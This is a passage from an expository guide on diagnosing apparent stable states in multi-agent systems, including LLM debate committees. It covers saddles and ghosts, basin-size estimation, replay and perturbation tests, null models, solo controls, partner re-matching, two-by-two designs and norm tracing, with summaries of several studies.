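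Different measures can also give different impressions of the same discussion. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) reports on 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models worked out short labels for online comments. The average similarity between labels rose only slightly. But in groups of three and five, the labels' intrinsic dimension, a rough count of the independent ways in which they vary, fell much more sharply, mostly after the first exchange. The models read summaries of one another's messages, so they may just have copied each other's wording. Nobody disturbed the groups afterwards to see whether they would return to their labels.

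Repeating a whole conversation gives another kind of evidence. Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues, in *Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations*, typically ran each debate 50 times, with 40 rounds per run, and measured how far apart the runs were. In debates between two agents, they plotted the average of all opinions expressed so far in each run as a point in a triangle with an opinion at each corner. For one Llama model, the spread between runs fell from 0.42 at turn 2 to 0.16 at the end.

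An average of many opinions varies less than an average of few, so the shrinking spread does not by itself show that the runs were heading for the same place. If every response were a random pick among the three opinions, the spread would fall from 0.41 after two responses to 0.09 after 40. For the four models that Mascagni and colleagues tested, the spread ended between 0.12 and 0.25, so the runs stayed further apart than random picks would have. Each run probably kept to its own mix of opinions. Averaging only the last few responses would show more clearly where the runs ended.

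### States that only look stable

A group can stay almost still for a long time without being in an attractor. Near a saddle, an offset grows exponentially, but it may start out tiny. At a growth rate of 2, an offset of 0.01 reaches 0.1 after 1.2 units of time, while an offset of $10^{-15}$, typical of a computer's rounding errors, takes 16 units. A simulation can therefore end before the group has visibly left the saddle, which is how four robots once seemed to settle in the wrong rectangle. Adding small random disturbances to every variable makes the group leave the saddle sooner.

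A resting state can also leave a slow region behind when a change in conditions removes it. Researchers call this region a *ghost*. In the equation

$$\dot x = \mu + x^2,$$

there are two resting states if $\mu$ is slightly below zero and none if it is slightly above. But $x$ still moves very slowly near zero, and takes about $\pi/\sqrt{\mu}$ units of time to get past. At $\mu = 0.0001$ that is 314 units. If $x$ starts far below zero, it moves only from −0.006 to 0.005 between times 100 and 200, so a run that ended at 200 would appear to have settled.

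*Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (2023) argues that ghosts explain long pauses in noisy systems better than saddles do, because noise soon knocks a system off a saddle but the region around a ghost remains slow to cross. The algorithm in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) identifies ghosts from recorded runs and distinguishes them from saddles.

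A simple check is to plot how fast the state changes. As the system approaches a resting state, the speed keeps falling towards zero, but near a ghost it reaches a minimum and then rises. The engineer should also run the system for longer to see whether the conclusion changes. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) calculates the chance that a system stays in a basin up to a given time, so the estimate depends on run length. In its example, these estimates approach the long-run value only beyond a certain time scale.

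### Estimating the basin

To estimate the size of a basin, the engineer runs the system from many random starts and counts how many runs end in the attractor. If $s$ of $L$ runs do, the estimated share is $\hat\beta = s/L$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\beta(1-\hat\beta)}{L}}.$$

If 12 of 60 runs end in the attractor, the estimated share is 20 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points. But if none do, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the runs had proved that the basin doesn't exist. If the true share is $p$, all 60 runs miss the attractor with probability $(1-p)^{60}$. At $p=0.05$ this is still 4.6 per cent, so a share of about 5 per cent remains plausible. At that share, a group that restarts 20 times a day would get stuck once a day on average. Lowering this upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs, none of which end in the attractor.

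The same problem comes up when every run reaches the attractor. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) used 200 starts for each of 5,000 network nodes and handled both cases with an adjusted estimate whose error is never zero.

The result also depends on which starting states the engineer chooses. Sixty runs of a freshly started server don't test how it behaves after a surge, so the starting states should resemble the conditions the system will begin in or that real faults will leave it in.

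In a system with randomness, the same start can lead to different attractors, so each start belongs to a basin only with some probability. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) shows that running each of many starts once still estimates a basin's average share of starts as precisely as it would without randomness. With 200 starts and a share of 50 per cent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. But to estimate the probability for one particular start, the engineer has to run it many times.

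Where basins are finely interwoven, rounding errors can determine which attractor a single run reaches. According to *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016), the estimated share of runs that reach each attractor may still be reliable. The engineer can check this by repeating the estimate at a different numerical precision. If the share changes by less than the sampling error, rounding has little effect on the estimate.

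### An order for the causal tests

Once the state has passed these checks, the engineer can look for its cause. It makes sense to start with tests that need few changes to the system:

1. Disturb the settled group in several directions.
2. Compare it with a null model.
3. Run the agents alone.
4. Switch off learning.
5. Give the agents new partners.
6. Swap the policy and the environment in a two-by-two design.

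An early result can save later work. If a small push ends the state for good, there may be no attractor to explain.

### Replay first, then disturb

Before disturbing a group, the engineer should replay its run without any disturbance. If the replay differs from the original, it will be hard to tell the effect of a disturbance from ordinary variation.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) followed this rule with a committee of five agents, all running the same small Qwen model. The committee spent 20 rounds choosing between three designs for national health coverage. At each step, the model chose the highest-scoring next token. All 1,280 undisturbed replays in the main test matched the original exactly. The researchers then altered the numbers inside the model at a single step and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

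The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 per cent) where the two best tokens had nearly equal scores, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the best token was far ahead. In a separate test, disturbances meant to narrow the gap between the two best tokens changed the text in 43 per cent of trials, while disturbances of the same size in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5 per cent. Testing only the second direction would have made the text seem almost impossible to disturb.

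The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only three ended in a different decision. Whether the committee recovered therefore depends on whether the engineer records its words or its vote. (The researchers selected these cases, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token changes a decision.)

The largest disturbances were as big as the internal signal, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai treat them as stress tests, not examples of natural noise. With the two largest sizes excluded, the text changed in 3.7 per cent of trials at the sensitive positions and still in none at the others.

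A disturbance can be so unusual that the response is hard to interpret. If a forced price sends a pricing program to a part of its table that it rarely used in training, the program's next price may be almost arbitrary. A language model that receives a garbled message may react to the garbling rather than to the change in the situation. The response is easier to interpret when the disturbance is an ordinary sentence planted in an agent's notes, as researchers did with pricing agents. The engineer can also check whether undisturbed runs ever come close to the disturbed state.

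If a system returns to a state after a disturbance, that shows the state is stable but doesn't identify what makes it stable. The robots in the corridor returned to their line because of the walls, and pushing them along the corridor would not have revealed the walls' role.

### Comparing with a null model

Researchers can sometimes build a null model by shuffling a record they already have. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this method on a game in which ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so they need to respond differently from one another to succeed.

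One shuffle reassigned guesses among the agents, which removed any lasting differences between them. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which kept each agent's habits but broke the moment-to-moment match between agents. If a pattern is just as strong after the time shift, individual habits are enough to explain it.

With plain instructions, the groups showed strong patterns over time but little coordination between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced lasting differences between the agents. When the prompt also told agents to think about what the others might do, their differences began to complement one another.

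Rejecting a null model rules out only that model. All the agents receive the same feedback, and a time shift disrupts their shared response to it as well as any coordination between them. Riedl therefore needed other comparisons, and the results also held against baselines without coordination.

### Running the agents alone

When agents in a group converge, they may have influenced one another, or each may have changed its answer independently. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with a control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone.

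Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the questions on which the agents disagreed. Each agent then answered again under separate conditions, always starting from its original answer. In one condition it saw nothing from the other agents, and in another it saw their answers but not their reasoning.

Agents changed their answers in 47 per cent of cases when they saw the others' answers, but also in 37 per cent of cases when they did not. Among the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it could not see the others', it adopted another agent's answer 29.3 per cent of the time when it could see one.

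That last figure probably overstates social influence. An agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try, even without peers. A second run without peers would show how often this happens. The overall rise from 37 to 47 per cent doesn't have this problem, but it is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The solo result depends on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test, 8.8 per cent of answers changed when the prompt asked for an answer again, and 16.7 per cent changed when it asked the agent to reconsider. The prompts in the solo and group conditions should therefore differ only in the information about peers. The solo result also varies by model. When working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent.

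Social influence sometimes helped. Of the 960 adopted answers, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. When the agents also saw one another's reasoning, their majority vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time, the same as when they reconsidered alone.

A solo test covers only the situations an agent can reach alone, so a clean result doesn't rule out the policy as the cause. In the naming game, for example, the agents' bias appeared only after several encounters.

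### Freezing policies and changing partners

If a state persists after the engineer switches off learning, the agents' current policies are enough to maintain it. Freezing the policies also makes other tests easier to interpret because the agents can't adapt to them, as in the audit of pricing programs. It does not show how the agents reached the state, or whether further learning would have led them out of it.

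A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its memory keeps changing, so the engineer has to hold the memory fixed too to get a comparable test. Deleting the memory is a different test because it may also remove information the agent needs for its task.

If a state recurs with most of an agent's new partners in a re-matching test, it probably comes from that agent's policy. If the state disappears, the original combination of agents may have mattered, but unfamiliar partners can disrupt any kind of coordination. The engineer should therefore also re-match agents from groups that never got stuck, to see how often new pairs reach the state anyway.

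Ko and Geiping's mixed debates show that two different models need not end up between the points where each usually ends when paired with a copy of itself. Their replies landed off the straight line between those points, by an average of 73 to 89 per cent of the line's length. Some of this offset is ordinary variation between runs, but some may come from the pairing itself.

When re-matching is impractical, a mathematical model can estimate what each agent contributes. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) gives every agent a hidden anchor, a belief that keeps influencing it while its neighbours influence it in other directions. The model recovers these anchors from records of discussions, which settled within the range of the anchors. Such a model can separate the two influences only if its equations are right. Pairing the agents with new partners would test whether they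 keep the same anchors.

### Swapping the policy and the environment

The previous tests can suggest a cause, but the engineer has to vary both the policy and the environment to separate their effects. The table uses invented numbers for three fleets of warehouse robots. For each combination of software and floor layout, it gives the share of 50 runs that end in gridlock.

| Fleet (invented numbers) | Old software, old layout | New software, old layout | Old software, new layout | New software, new layout |
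|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: policy effect | 90% | 10% | 86% | 14% |
| B: environment effect | 90% | 86% | 12% | 10% |
| C: effect of the combination | 90% | 12% | 10% | 8% |

In fleet A, new software stops the gridlock in either layout. In fleet B, a new layout stops it with either software. In fleet C, either change alone stops it, because only the combination of old software and old layout causes gridlock.

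An engineer who changed only the software would see nearly the same improvement in fleets A and C, and might blame the old software in both. The third column shows that, in the new layout, the old software still causes gridlock in fleet A but not in fleet C.

The engineer measures the effect of the combination by subtracting the new software's benefit in the new layout from its benefit in the old one. This gives $(90-10)-(86-14)=8$ points for fleet A, 2 for fleet B and $(90-12)-(10-8)=76$ for fleet C. With 50 runs in each cell, the margin of error is about ±18 points, so the effect is clear only for fleet C.

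The same design can test a combination of agents, such as the polite and pushy people at the door, with the partner's policy in place of the layout.

A two-by-two test covers only two policies and two environments, and each "new" version may differ from the old one in several ways. Comparing checkpoints of one model narrows the difference between policies, but each training stage changes many things at once. The old policy may also have been built for the old environment, so a swap can test how well a policy works in an unfamiliar environment instead of what sustained the original state.

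*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* provides part of such a comparison. In tests with five open models, delayed corrections made the agents' beliefs swing back and forth. The swings disappeared when the task was to give grounded answers to factual questions. The task is part of the environment, so this shows that the environment matters, but not whether a different policy would also have stopped the swings.

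### A committee with and without its chair

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, combined a two-by-two design with ablation tests. Committees of five agents discussed policy questions for 20 rounds, usually 20 times under each condition. The researchers set the models to avoid random choices, but identical prompts to the company's server still produced different replies in 40 to 50 per cent of trials. They therefore measured how quickly supposedly identical runs drifted apart, by fitting

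$$D(t) \propto e^{\lambda t}$$

to the average distance $D$ between the committees' preferences in rounds 3 to 20. A positive $\lambda$ means that the runs moved apart.

In some committees, each agent had a role, such as chair or defender of individual rights. In others, no agent did. The roles are part of the environment, because they come from the prompts. The researchers also varied the policies by using either one model for all five agents or five different models. For a question about health coverage, $\lambda$ and the growth in distance that it implies were:

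| | No roles | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.022 (1.5-fold) | 0.054 (2.5-fold) |
| Five models | 0.095 (5-fold) | 0.052 (2.4-fold) |

For this question, roles made the runs drift apart faster with one model but more slowly with five.

The comparison doesn't show that mixing models causes instability, because a mixed committee might drift more due to the particular models it includes. All the single-model committees in the comparison used GPT-4.1-mini. When Shimao and colleagues tested single-model committees of five different models on an immigration question without roles, GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest $\lambda$, at 0.005, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.069. The effect of roles also varied, raising $\lambda$ for GPT-4.1-mini on six of 12 questions and lowering it on the other six.

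For the ablation test, the researchers deleted the chair's instructions but left the agent in place, so the committee still had five members. On the immigration question, nine of 20 committees with all their roles reached a different decision from the majority of runs. Without the chair's instructions, none of 20 did, and $\lambda$ fell from 0.084 to 0.030. Deleting any other role had a smaller effect. (None in 20 still allows a rate of up to about 14 per cent.)

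Without the chair's instructions, the committees also took longer to reach a majority, with a median of 16 rounds instead of two. The chair, whose job was to combine the members' views and move them towards consensus, may have pushed the committees towards an early majority that depended on small differences at the start. Deleting the chair's instructions lowered $\lambda$ on all five questions tested, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

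The length of the agents' memory also seems to matter. When agents saw the last three arguments instead of the last 15, $\lambda$ fell for all four questions tested. This supports the idea that earlier arguments feed back into later ones and amplify small differences. The researchers didn't measure whether the shorter memory made decisions better or worse.

They also tried six wordings of the immigration question, running each only once. Four led to one decision and two to another. Since runs with identical wording had split eleven to nine, this result provides almost no evidence about the effect of wording.

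The different decisions suggest that a committee can end up in more than one state. To find out whether those states are attractors, researchers would have to let a committee settle, disturb it and see whether it returned.

### Tracing a norm through a network

An engineer may not be able to stop the agents in a large running network or give them new partners. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that looks for a harmful norm, such as hoarding a shared resource, while the agents keep working. The designers must state in advance what counts as a violation.

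The system records the agents' actions and messages and looks for lasting changes in their behaviour. A common method is to keep a running total of how far a measurement exceeds its normal level. Suppose a network normally has no more than 12 retries a minute, and an alarm sounds when the total excess passes 20. If retries rise to 15 a minute, the total grows by 3 a minute and the alarm sounds after seven minutes. A single minute with 20 retries adds only 8, which is not enough to set off the alarm.

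The system then graphs which events influenced which others. It uses Granger tests, which check whether agent A's past behaviour improves predictions of agent B's behaviour made from B's own past. Alqithami calls this an approximation of cause, because the system has no complete set of experiments to learn from. If a third agent influences A first and B later, the test may wrongly suggest that A influenced B.

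In simulations, the system took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. When 10 per cent of the agents were adversaries, it ranked the right suspect first 97 per cent of the time. Unintended attractors are harder to trace because there may be no agent at fault.

The system divides responsibility by checking, for every possible subset of agents, whether the event would still have happened if only those agents could influence it. When two robots block a passage, each gets a score of one half, whether the jam requires both robots or either one alone would have caused it. An ablation test distinguishes the two cases, because removing one robot clears the passage only if the jam required both.
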